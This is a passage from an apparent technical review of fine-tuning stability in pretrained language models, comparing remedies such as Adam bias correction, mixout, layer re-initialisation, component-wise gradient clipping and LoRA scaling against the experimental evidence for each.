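The best run improved by less than a point on both MRPC and CoLA, while the mean rose by 6 points on MRPC and 16 on CoLA, so the recipe helps mainly by preventing bad runs. It takes almost seven times as many steps, but Mosbach and colleagues argue that it saves computing time overall because people need fewer repeat runs.

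#### When a small spread is a bad sign

Most of the default recipe's 25 runs on RTE probably failed, since all but the best averaged 50.2%, below the majority baseline. The standard deviation across all 25 runs was still only 4.5 points, smaller than the 7.9 points that Mosbach and colleagues measured with mixout, whose runs averaged 65.3%.

When scores have two peaks, the standard deviation is largest if half the runs fail. If a recipe almost always fails, a remedy that makes half the runs succeed will therefore increase the standard deviation.

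Measures based on the model's internal vectors have the same weakness. To get enough failed runs to study, Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate to 0.00005 for BERT-large and 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large. They then compared the vectors that different runs produced in each layer. By two of their three measures, the failed runs were more alike than the successful ones, presumably because most layers in the failed runs had barely changed from the pretrained weights. The experiment also shows why the recipe needs a small learning rate, since 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed at these higher rates even with bias correction on.

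### Does longer training help by itself?

The 20-epoch recipe differs from the default in both bias correction and length. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of length by using bias correction throughout. Besides MNLI, where longer training helped most, they tested seven other tasks. For each dataset, they chose the best length using eight seeds and then trained 20 models at that length. These are some of their test scores:

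| Dataset | Three epochs | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, full | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.3 ± 1.9 |
| STS-B, full | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 89.6 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC, full | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CoLA, full | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 62.4 ± 1.7 |
| MRPC, 1,000 examples | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 |
| CoLA, 1,000 examples | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 |
| STS-B, 1,000 examples | 84.7 ± 1.4 | 88.0 ± 0.4 |
| Duplicate questions, 1,000 examples | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 |

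Longer training helped most with 1,000 examples. On the full datasets, it helped on RTE and slightly on STS-B, but not on MRPC or CoLA. Zhang and colleagues found no single training length that suited every task, and they recommend tuning the length when runs are unstable.

They also checked each model ten times during training and kept the best version, so a decline towards the end of a long run would have had little effect on its score. Mosbach and colleagues provide the evidence that training to the end is safe, since their RTE models kept their accuracy at very low training losses.

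#### Why accuracy can hold while the loss gets worse

Accuracy depends only on which class has the higher score, whereas the loss also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the correct class scores 4.6 higher than the other class on every training example. The model then gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and the loss is 0.01. If further training multiplies all the scores by 2.5, the gap grows to 11.5 and the training loss falls to 0.00001. The predicted labels don't change, so accuracy stays the same on any dataset.

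The loss on new examples can still rise sharply. A mistake made with a gap of 4.6 adds about 4.6 to the total loss, and when the gap grows to 11.5, the same mistake adds about 11.5. A model that is wrong on 30% of the development set could therefore have a much higher loss there after 20 epochs than after three, with the same accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues say overfitting was not a problem, but for the development set they plotted only accuracy, so their results do not show whether the loss rose.

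### Two epochs for generative models

For generative models, recent evidence seems to contradict the advice to train longer. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models to reproduce example answers token by token, using data from four companies' real tasks. Their main epoch study used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained each model on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each epoch count.

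In every combination of model, method and task, the loss on held-out answers reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose. On the harder tasks, it had risen by 40% to 120% after eight epochs. But when another language model graded the models' answers, the grades did not fall over those eight epochs. O'Neill and colleagues describe the grades in one place as holding steady or rising and in another as not improving, so any gain was probably small. The grader is not fully independent of the training, because the researchers revised the example answers until they passed the same evaluation.

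Longer training most clearly harmed other abilities. On IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, scores fell with more epochs in about half the combinations, and LoRA did not prevent this. The steepest reported fall was for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Untuned models of this size scored 0.78, so most of the drop in this case came after the second epoch.

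Repetition may not be the only cause of the low scores. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model for eight epochs, it scored 0.15 on IFEval with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with one that fell during training. The loss on held-out answers was almost the same in both runs. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a high learning rate late in training is partly responsible.

#### Why the advice differs

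The two sets of findings conflict less than the epoch counts suggest. In both, models still performed well on the trained task after long training. O'Neill and colleagues also measured held-out loss, which got worse, and general ability, which often got worse too. Mosbach and colleagues measured neither in their 20-epoch runs.

A classifier can also gain more from extra epochs than a generative model can. Its output layer starts from random weights, and a run with an unlucky seed may need many steps before it learns anything. A generative model keeps its pretrained output layer and can often produce plausible answers from the start. Its training data also contain far more to memorise, because every token of an answer is a target, while an RTE example has one label.

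Losing other abilities during fine-tuning matters less for a classifier than for a generative model. Even successful BERT runs became somewhat worse at filling in missing words, but this did not matter to people who only wanted a label. People who use a fine-tuned generative model may still want it to follow new instructions.

Two epochs is not a general rule for generative models either. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning. For a fixed number of weight updates, training for more epochs on a smaller dataset gave substantially better results than training for fewer epochs on a larger one, across all the models, benchmarks and data sources in the study. The paper suggests using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop, but does not explain why repetition helps.

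O'Neill and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fresh data. When they replaced repeated passes through 5,000 examples with passes through 10,000 fresh ones, keeping the total number of examples processed the same, the held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues found the advantage of fresh data in the loss, which had already proved a poor guide to task performance across epochs. They checked task performance in this experiment on only 50 examples per model, and the scores sometimes peaked at four epochs. Choosing the number of epochs for a generative model therefore requires task scores and a test of general ability as well as the held-out loss.

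## Do mixout and other regularisers prevent failed runs?

Before failed runs were traced to the missing bias correction, the best-known remedy was mixout, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019. Mixout is a regulariser, a constraint or source of noise that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely, and it is meant to hold BERT's weights near their pretrained values. Lee and colleagues had far fewer failed runs with mixout, but they trained with BERTAdam, which omits the bias correction. When Zhang and colleagues tested mixout again with bias-corrected Adam, most of the benefit disappeared. Several other remedies also did worse than first reported.

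### How mixout works

At every training step, mixout temporarily resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values. Each weight has a probability p of a reset. Mixout exaggerates the change in the remaining weights to compensate. For a weight with pretrained value u and current value w, the network uses

u, with probability p

u + (w − u) / (1 − p), with probability 1 − p.

If a weight was 1.0 after pretraining and is now 1.2, and p is 0.8, the network uses 1.0 four times in five. Otherwise it uses 1.0 + 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.0. The average is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.2, the weight's current value. Without the rescaling, the average would be 1.04, and the network would behave differently after training, when the mixing stops and every weight takes its current value.

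Lee and colleagues pick neurons at random and return all the weights leading out of each one to their pretrained values. In their main experiments, they left out the new output layer, which has no pretrained values.

Dropout is the same operation with zero in place of the pretrained value. With p at 0.8, the weight of 1.2 would become 0 four times in five and 6.0 otherwise, which again averages 1.2. BERT's usual dropout rate is only 0.1, so the weight would become 0 one time in ten and 1.33 otherwise. In this example, dropout at 0.1 and mixout at 0.8 disturb the weight equally, with a standard deviation of 0.4. But fine-tuning rarely moves a weight by as much as 20%, so mixout usually disturbs weights less. It has no effect at the first step, because every weight still has its pretrained value.

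### A penalty on distance, under a strong assumption

Lee and colleagues prove that mixout penalises distance from the pretrained weights. If L is the loss and ‖w − u‖² the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, then

average loss with mixing ≥ L(w) + ½ × mp/(1 − p) × ‖w − u‖².

The constant m is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. The penalty's strength, mp/(1 − p), is 2.3m when p is 0.7, 4m when p is 0.8 and 9m when p is 0.9.

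The proof relies on the variance that mixing adds. Mixing keeps each weight's average value the same but gives the weight a variance of (w − u)² × p/(1 − p), which is 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 in the example. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, this variance raises the average loss, more so for weights that have moved further from u.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed positive amount. Deep networks do not meet this condition. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, so a run has no other valley to get stuck in, whereas Mosbach and colleagues found a ridge between the valleys of failed and successful models. The theorem therefore excludes the problem that mixout is supposed to solve. Where the real loss curves downwards, the variation that mixout adds can lower the average loss and so reward distance from the pretrained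 weights.

The result still describes the direction of the effect in simple cases. Lee and colleagues confirmed it in a linear regression, where the fitted line moved towards the target weights as p increased. In a small digit-recognition network, mixout also left the weights closer to their pretrained values than dropout did.

### Twenty restarts per task

In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times with each method on each task, for three epochs, with batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. They used the same 20 random initialisations for every method. The table gives the mean score on the development set, with the best run in brackets.

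| Task | Dropout 0.1 and ordinary weight decay | Decay towards pretrained weights, 0.01 | Mixout, p = 0.7 | Mixout, p = 0.8 | Mixout, p = 0.9 | Mixout, p = 0.7, with decay towards pretrained weights, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 (73.6) | 56.3 (71.5) | 61.6 (74.0) | 64.0 (74.0) | 64.3 (73.3) | 65.3 (74.4) |
| MRPC | 83.4 (90.4) | 86.2 (91.6) | 87.1 (91.1) | 89.0 (90.7) | 88.2 (91.4) | 87.8 (91.8) |
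| CoLA | 38.8 (63.3) | 41.9 (65.6) | 57.4 (62.1) | 57.9 (63.8) | 55.2 (63.4) | 51.9 (64.0) |
| STS-B | 82.4 (90.3) | 85.4 (90.5) | 89.6 (90.3) | 89.4 (90.3) | 89.4 (90.0) | 89.6 (90.6) |

Mixout raised the mean score on every task but never changed the best score by much more than a point. It helped mainly by preventing failed runs. On CoLA, seven of the 20 standard runs failed, but only one did with mixout at 0.7. If the failed runs scored zero, the successful runs averaged about the same with mixout (60.4) as without it (59.7).

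A separate test on RTE gives stronger evidence that mixout helps. Lee and colleagues removed weight decay and tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. At least 15 of 20 runs failed at each rate, but only four of 20 failed with mixout at 0.8. Because runs with no dropout also failed this often, mixout must do more than remove dropout's noise.

On the much larger SST dataset, standard runs averaged 93.4% and runs with both mixout and decay towards the pretrained weights averaged 93.5%, which is essentially no gain. Mixout also slows training. A run on RTE took 843 seconds instead of 636, about a third longer, though this still takes less time than repeating failed runs.

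### The re-test with bias correction

Zhang and colleagues compared mixout and the other remedies on the same four tasks, again with BERT-large, three epochs and 20 seeds, but with Adam's bias correction switched on. They tuned each method over a similar number of settings, trying five values of p between 0.1 and 0.9 for mixout, and scored the models on data they had not used for tuning. These are their results on MRPC and STS-B:

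| Method, with bias correction | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 89.0 ± 0.6 |
| Mixout | 90.4 ± 1.4 | 89.2 ± 0.4 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 89.0 ± 0.5 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 91.3 ± 1.1 | 89.2 ± 0.4 |
| Re-initialised top layers | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
| Training on MNLI first | 91.8 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.3 |

With BERTAdam, the best mixout setting raised the mean by 5.6 points on MRPC and 7.2 on STS-B. With bias correction, mixout lowered the mean by 0.4 points on MRPC and raised it by 0.2 on STS-B. Zhang and colleagues found mixout's effect inconsistent across the four tasks. They suggest that mixout and weight decay had been easing the difficulty BERTAdam created.

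The re-test could not show whether mixout prevents failures, because none of the 20 standard runs failed on any of the four tasks once bias correction was on. Mixout might still help where runs fail despite the correction, as three or four of 20 apparently did with RoBERTa-large on RTE. Adding mixout to those runs would be a simple test, and more informative than another comparison on BERT-large.

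#### An uneven comparison

Mosbach and colleagues also report that their 20-epoch recipe beats mixout, with a standard deviation on CoLA of 1.8 points against 20.9, but the two methods were not tested under the same conditions. The means and best scores they give for mixout are identical to those in the last column of Lee and colleagues' results above, which come from three-epoch runs with BERTAdam. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models for 20 epochs with bias correction.

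That setting is also a poor choice for CoLA, where its mean is 51.9, compared with 57.9 for mixout at 0.8 without the added decay. The complete 20-epoch recipe is better than mixout added to the old recipe, but this comparison doesn't show what mixout would add to the new one.

### What mixout was probably doing

Lee and colleagues designed mixout to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but it also helped when applied to the new output layer, which has no pretrained knowledge to forget. Adding mixout to that layer, with its random starting weights as the target, raised the mean score on RTE from 61.6% to 66.5%. Dropout at 0.7 on the same layer lowered it to 57.2%. Keeping the output layer close to its starting weights must therefore help for some reason other than preventing forgetting.

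One possible explanation is that mixout shortens Adam's steps. A weight gets no gradient in the steps where mixout resets it, and in the other steps the rescaling multiplies its gradient by 1/(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.8 and a weight has a steady gradient g. Adam then receives 5g in one step out of five and zero in the rest. The average gradient is still g, but the average squared gradient is 25g² / 5 = 5g². Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so the average step is 1/√5, or 45%, of its usual length.

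Mixout multiplies the average step for a steady gradient by about √(1 − p), or 0.55 at p = 0.7 and 0.32 at p = 0.9. On RTE, BERTAdam's effective learning rate peaks at about 0.00012, six times the intended value. Mixout at p = 0.8 would lower that to roughly 0.00005, which would remove much of the excess but still be too high.

This would explain why mixout helped so much with BERTAdam and so little with bias correction. It would also explain why mixout gave no gain on SST, where three epochs take about 6,300 steps and BERTAdam's error at the end of warm-up is only about 50%. None of these studies tests the explanation. One test would be to run BERTAdam without mixout at 45% of the usual learning rate. If shorter steps explain mixout's benefit, about as few runs should fail as with mixout at 0.8.

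The penalty on distance may also contribute. The two effects are hard to separate, because shorter steps also leave the weights closer to where they started.

### Decay towards the pretrained weights

A variant of weight decay keeps weights near their pretrained values more directly, by pulling them slightly towards those values at every step instead of towards zero. Lee and colleagues found that it did little to prevent failed runs. On CoLA, six of 20 runs failed with a strength of 0.01, compared with seven without it. Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement either.

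The pull toward the pretrained weights was probably too weak to matter, so the results don't show that staying close to them is useless. In AdamW, the pull at each step is the learning rate times the decay strength times the distance w − u. A CoLA run has 804 steps with an average learning rate of about 0.00001. Even at a strength of 0.1, the highest that Lee and colleagues tried, the pull would undo less than 0.1% of the distance over the whole run. The strongest setting in the re-test was ten times higher and would still undo less than 1%.

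The scores fit this calculation. As Lee and colleagues raised the strength from 0.01 to 0.10, the mean score on RTE showed no trend, going from 56.3% to 51.5%, 57.0% and then 54.6%. In the re-test, ordinary weight decay gave exactly the same means and standard deviations on MRPC and STS-B as standard fine-tuning. These experiments therefore give little evidence about whether a stronger pull would prevent failures.

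### Fresh top layers and slower lower layers

Re-initialisation discards the pretrained weights at the top of the network, which mixout would protect. It replaces them with values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, as at the start of BERT's pretraining.

In the re-test, this was the most effective remedy that needed no extra data. Replacing only the small layer that prepares the summary vector helped, and also replacing some transformer layers helped more. The worst runs improved more than the best ones. The best number of layers to replace differed between tasks, so it is one more setting to tune.

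Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each layer's weights moved from their starting values. The top layers moved less when they started from random numbers than from pretrained weights. This suggests that the pretrained top layers are so specialised in predicting missing words that training must first undo some of that specialisation. When ten layers started from random numbers, however, the bottom layers moved further, presumably because the network had lost features it needed.

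Re-initialisation helps less when training is longer. On RTE, it raised the mean by 3.1 points after three epochs, but by only 0.8 when both versions trained longer.

Unlike mixout, re-initialisation has some evidence in its favour where bias correction is not enough. It apparently removed the failures of RoBERTa-large on RTE, but it did not help ELECTRA-large on CoLA, where the standard deviation was 20.4 points without it and 20.1 with it.

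Another remedy keeps all the pretrained layers but trains the lower ones more slowly, because they are assumed to hold more general knowledge. Each layer's learning rate is a fixed fraction of the rate of the layer above. With a fraction of 0.9, the lowest of 24 layers learns at about 9% of the top layer's rate, and with 0.95 at about 31%.

Zhang and colleagues tried both fractions and found the benefit inconsistent. Their ELECTRA runs used that model's published recipe, which includes layer-wise learning rates with a fraction of 0.9. About two of the 20 runs on CoLA still seem to have failed, perhaps because of the recipe's high learning rate, so layer-wise rates do not reliably prevent failures.

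### Training on a larger task first

Phang and colleagues took a different approach in 2018. They fine-tuned the model on a large labelled dataset before the small one, and found that scores rose and varied less between runs. In the re-test, Zhang and colleagues used MNLI as the first task.

The mean on RTE rose from 69.5% to 81.8%, by far the largest gain from any remedy. The other tasks gained one point or less. In both MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence entails another, so a model that has learned MNLI has already learned most of what RTE requires. The standard runs had no failures, so the gain on RTE must come from better models rather than fewer failures.

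Intermediate training is worth considering when a large, closely related dataset exists. It takes a lot of compute if the only goal is to deal with failed runs, since the first stage takes about 36,800 steps, compared with 234 for a complete RTE run.

### Clipping each component separately

Standard gradient clipping computes one gradient norm for the whole network and, if that norm is too large, scales down all the gradients by the same factor. Yang and Ma (2022), in *Improving Stability of Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models via Component-Wise Gradient Norm Clipping*, instead clip the gradients of each weight matrix and each set of bias terms separately.

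They arrived at this method after a failed attempt to reduce forgetting. They trained only the top layer of BERT-large on RTE, then the top two, and so on downwards. The pretrained weights changed less than in full fine-tuning, but accuracy was much worse. Resetting the model to its pretrained weights before each round improved results but made the runs less stable, and accuracy peaked only when almost all the layers were being trained. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values was therefore not enough to produce a good model.

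Yang and Ma conclude that the layers they trained first had settled and could no longer adapt to those that began training later. They believe a similar imbalance occurs in full fine-tuning, where some components have much larger gradients than others. They plotted one layer's gradient norms in a failed run and a successful one. In the successful run, the norms stayed bounded and followed roughly the same course in all components.

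Clipping can make a difference even though Adam's steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradients. It shrinks sudden large gradients but leaves small ones alone, so a few extreme gradients no longer dominate Adam's running averages. Yang and Ma do not examine this explanation.

They trained BERT-large for five epochs with a clipping threshold of 0.05, and compared the results with those from bias correction alone and with the figures Mosbach and colleagues had published. Each row covers 25 runs.

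| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction alone | 70.6 ± 4.0 | 89.2 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 11.1 |
| 20-epoch recipe (Mosbach and colleagues) | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |
| Component-wise clipping | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 90.5 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 1.7 |

Clipping matched the 20-epoch recipe on MRPC and CoLA in a quarter of the epochs. Its lead on RTE is less convincing, because bias correction alone already beat the 20-epoch recipe there by 3.3 points, so the two groups' set-ups probably differed in other ways.

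Yang and Ma's test is cleaner because it varies only the clipping threshold. On CoLA, every threshold from 0.01 to 1 gave a mean between 61.4 and 62.2 and a standard deviation of at most 1.7. At a threshold of 5, where clipping rarely occurs, the mean fell to 57.3 and the standard deviation rose to 15.4. About two failed runs in 25 would produce these figures. This is good evidence that clipping prevented failures that bias correction had not, but it comes from one model and one task.

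### Adding noise

Some regularisers add noise. NoisyTune adds a little to the pretrained weights before fine-tuning begins. LNSR adds it to the vectors inside the network during training and penalises large changes in the outputs of later layers. The idea behind both is that a model that tolerates small disturbances should be less sensitive to random differences between runs.

Bui and Wang compared the two methods with ordinary fine-tuning when they introduced DSGD, their own remedy. The table gives the accuracy and its standard deviation over ten seeds, both averaged over six tasks.

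| Method | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.7 ± 11.1 | 77.7 ± 2.4 |
| LNSR | 78.0 ± 10.2 | 75.1 ± 3.1 |
| NoisyTune | 71.3 ± 8.7 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |

Neither method solved the problem. LNSR helped RoBERTa-large on MRPC, raising the mean score from 84.9% to 88.4% and reducing the standard deviation from 5.3 points to 1.6. But on MultiRC, it lowered the mean from 74.1% to 66.1%.

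NoisyTune's smaller average spread is misleading because it includes a standard deviation of zero on COPA, where all ten runs of both models collapsed and scored exactly 55%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 74.7% and 79.4% there. Such a uniform failure might mean that the noise was too strong for COPA, rather than that the method can never work on it.

Bui and Wang suspect the noise destroys some of the pretrained knowledge. If so, it must matter where in the model this happens, because Zhang and colleagues got better results after replacing the weights of whole layers at the top of BERT with random numbers.

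Averaging weights from several points late in a run, a common way to reduce randomness, also did not reliably prevent failures. With RoBERTa-large, it gave a mean of 80.5% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Averaging doesn't rescue a collapsed run because the nearby sets of weights have all collapsed too.

### Mixout after the BERT years

Researchers still compare newer methods with mixout. *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024) compared it with methods including warm-up with bias correction and longer training, but used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. BERT-base does not suffer from failed runs, so such a comparison mostly concerns smaller differences between seeds.

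*Generalizable and Stable Finetuning of Pretrained Language Models on Low-Resource Texts* (2024) tested mixout as a baseline with eight values of p. The paper's own method beat the best baseline by an average of 6.4 points with 300 training examples, but by only 1.7 points with 1,000. These figures are differences in mean scores over ten seeds, not counts of failed runs. Bui and Wang (2026) did examine failed runs, but they did not include mixout in their comparison.

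More recent work has used mixout for a different purpose, to make models more robust when test data differ from training data. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, tested it mainly on image classifiers, with mixed results. On DomainNet, where they trained on one style of image and tested on others, mixout averaged 67.3%, better than full fine-tuning (61.5%) but worse than the original model without fine-tuning (70.1%).

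The GMixout paper argues that a fixed pretrained target limits how well a model can adapt when the new task is very different from its pretraining data. On a set of wildlife photographs that the original model could hardly classify, mixout scored 43.5 on images from familiar locations, against 46.5 for full fine-tuning. GMixout modifies mixout by keeping each random mask for many steps and updating the target to follow the model as it learns. It reached 51.8 on the photographs and 72.6% on DomainNet.

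Mixout did better in the only language experiment by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, which they describe as preliminary. They fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments and measured accuracy on the demographic group where the model did worst. Mixout scored 67.6%, compared with 63.6% for full fine-tuning and 58.5% for LoRA. GMixout scored 69.0%.

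## Do supervised runs still fail in today's large models?

Mixout and the other remedies date mostly from a time when fine-tuning meant adding a randomly initialised output layer to BERT. People now mostly fine-tune large models to produce text, so the model keeps its pretrained output layer. Most large models also use Pre-LN or a variant of it, standard optimisers include Adam's bias correction, and many people use LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

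The first change makes the most difference at the start of a run. A new BERT classifier starts at chance level, with a loss of ln 2. A generative model that guessed at random among 150,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 11.9 nats per token, but a pretrained model starts far below that. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-4-12B to locate liver lesions in CT scans, and every run started at 0.653 nats, a typical probability of 0.52 for each correct token. Such a run can't get stuck at chance level because it doesn't start there, but it can still fail to improve or get worse.

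Turning a modern model into a classifier still requires adding a randomly initialized output layer, so the old failures remain possible. Bui and Wang trained Llama-3.2-1B this way, and all their runs with focal loss collapsed.

### A sweep of 1,008 settings

O'Neill and colleagues at the model-hosting company Baseten counted how often generative runs fail. They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for one epoch on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. They varied the learning rate and batch size and used both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Free text has no majority baseline, so they checked whether each model's loss on held-out answers ended below its loss before fine-tuning. The loss ended lower in 970 of the 1,008 planned settings.

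| Method | Learning rates | Settings | No better than the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000003 to 0.0001 | 288 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0.00003 to 0.001 | 576 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0.003 | 144 | 38 |

All 38 failures were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate, 0.003, which is three times the rate that worked best. In another 24 LoRA runs at 0.003, the loss ended clearly above its lowest point but still below the untuned model's. In total, about 43% of the runs at this rate went wrong to some degree. None of the 864 runs at lower rates or with full fine-tuning failed. Some of those runs lasted only 78 steps, a third as long as the RTE runs in which BERT-large failed about half the time.

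The sweep is limited evidence that failures have gone away, for three reasons. Each setting ran with a fixed seed, so the sweep could miss an occasional unlucky seed. The training answers had all passed the customer's evaluation, so the data were cleaner than most. And a run counted as a success if it improved on the untuned model by any amount.

Larger models failed first. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama in the sweep, missed its baseline in all 16 settings at a learning rate of 0.003. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower best learning rates, but that conflicts with their own finding that the best LoRA rate is about 0.001 at every size. Instead, the highest rate a model can train at without failing seems to fall with size. Size is not the only factor, since the other eight models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, account for only 22 of the 38 failures.

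#### Why the schedule matters

The main sweep used cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve towards the end of the run. O'Neill and colleagues repeated part of it with a constant rate, using LoRA on Qwen3-8B with two datasets and three batch sizes. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the constant rate was slightly better in all six comparisons, presumably because that rate was already too low. At 0.001, cosine decay was better in all six, by an average of 0.045 nats.

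At a learning rate of 0.003, the runs with a constant rate ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their own lowest loss. This means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 5 to 150 after the best point in the run. With cosine decay, the final loss was 2.0 nats lower on average.

These runs diverged, whereas the loss in a stuck BERT run never moves. Overfitting can't explain the rise in loss, because the model saw each example only once. When grading the models' answers, the researchers had to exclude four diverged runs that produced text without stopping.

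### How LoRA starts

LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to each pretrained weight matrix W₀ that it adapts:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A.

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, and the constant α sets the scale. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

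Let G be the gradient that W would receive in full fine-tuning. By the chain rule,

gradient for B = (α/r) × G × Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) × Bᵀ × G,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Since B is zero, A has a zero gradient at the first step, and only B moves. This lasts for one step. As soon as B is no longer zero, A receives a small gradient, which Adam rescales. With the usual constants and a learning rate η, A's second step is already about 0.74η, provided its gradient is well above ε. A's zero gradient is therefore harmless, unlike the small gradients that persist in a stuck BERT run.

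If LoRA's matrices A and B both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, prove that this starting point is stationary for any original loss function. Such a run would resemble a stuck BERT run, except that its loss would stay at the pretrained model's level instead of at the level of random guessing.

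Starting A at random avoids this, but it makes the run depend on the seed. At first, B can use only the r combinations of inputs that A picks out. In Lee's experiment, four runs that differed only in LoRA's starting weights all learned the task, ending with a mean of 0.336 nats and a standard deviation of 0.019.

#### Scale and learning rate

The factor α/r acts much like a second learning rate. It scales both the gradients and the product BA. Adam largely cancels the scaling of the gradients but not that of BA, so doubling α roughly doubles the effect of each early step on the model.

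Moderate changes to α or the rank seem to be safe. With the learning rate at 0.001 and the rank at 64, O'Neill and colleagues tried an α of 16, 32 and 64, and the loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the best setting. They also varied the rank from 8 to 128 with α fixed at 32, so α/r ranged from 4 down to 0.25, and the losses differed by only about 0.01 nats. The difference may be small because a higher rank adds components to BA but shrinks the contribution of each.

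Larger changes to LoRA's scale, α/r, are riskier. A variant called rsLoRA divides α by √r instead of r, so that high-rank adapters still learn at a reasonable speed. At rank 64, this makes the scale eight times larger, so a learning rate chosen for ordinary LoRA may be too high. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) describes a speech recogniser that invented text and failed to stop when it should, and blames an α/r of 2, which was 25 times the lowest value tried. The runs also differed in rank, data and regularisation, so this is weak evidence about scale alone.

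Mu and Klabjan's analysis suggests why a constant rate can work at first and fail later. For plain gradient descent, they prove that the loss falls at every step if the learning rate is at most 1 and no higher than

1 / (4√2 × L × (‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + ‖G‖)),

where L limits how fast the gradient of the original loss can change. As the adapters grow, the guaranteed safe rate shrinks. Take a matrix with 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 64. A starts with a squared norm of about 64. Ten steps in the same direction at a rate of 0.003 bring B's entries to 0.03 and its squared norm to about 236. If G is small, the safe rate is then about a fifth of what it was at the start.

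Cosine decay lowers the learning rate while the adapters grow, which would explain why it limited the damage in the Baseten runs. But the theorem does not cover Adam, and a run with a learning rate above the limit will not necessarily fail.

### What Stable-LoRA stabilises

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-LoRA*, argue that A's random starting values cause a lasting instability. At each step, a layer's output changes partly because B is updated and partly because A is. Neither part should grow or shrink as models get wider, but A's starting values inflate the part due to B, and the imbalance persists because A stays large. They remedy this by multiplying A by 1 − λ at every step until its norm, divided by the layer's width, is no larger than B's.

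On five question-answering tasks, Stable-LoRA raised the average accuracy of four models by 0.5 to 2.1 points over ordinary LoRA. Part of the gain comes from how the scores were selected. The score for ordinary LoRA is the best of three runs, while the score for Stable-LoRA is the best of 12, three for each of four values of λ. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, this difference alone adds about 0.8 points. The datasets had no validation sets, so the best runs were chosen by their accuracy on the test questions.

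Stable-LoRA probably still gives a small real gain. Wu and colleagues list the results for each λ separately in a pooled version of the tasks. For two choices of which matrices to adapt, Stable-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA in 28 of 32 comparisons, mostly by less than half a point.

It is less clear whether the gain comes from removing the imbalance. At the mildest setting, a λ of 0.0005, at least 61% of each starting value in A would remain after a full run of 1,000 steps. The paper also says A's starting values lie between −1/n and 1/n, but this may be a misprint, because they would then be much smaller than the theory assumes.

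The experiments provide little evidence about failed runs, since ordinary LoRA never came close to collapsing in them. "Stability" in this paper also means almost the opposite of what it means in the Baseten sweep. The condition that Wu and colleagues want to restore breaks down when the learning rate is too small compared with A's starting values, whereas the Baseten runs diverged because the rate was too high.

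Another variant, LoRA+, gives B a higher learning rate than A. When Wu and colleagues tested it with a rate four times as high for B, it beat ordinary LoRA on average for only one of the four models. In *One Rate Is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the rate for each of the r components separately. They found that in Llama-2-7B, the fastest component of a typical adapter changed twice as fast as the slowest, and that the imbalance lasted throughout training. At rank 32, LoRA's update effectively used about 13 dimensions, compared with 27 for the closest rank-32 version of a full fine-tuning update. The slow components waste capacity without making the run fail.

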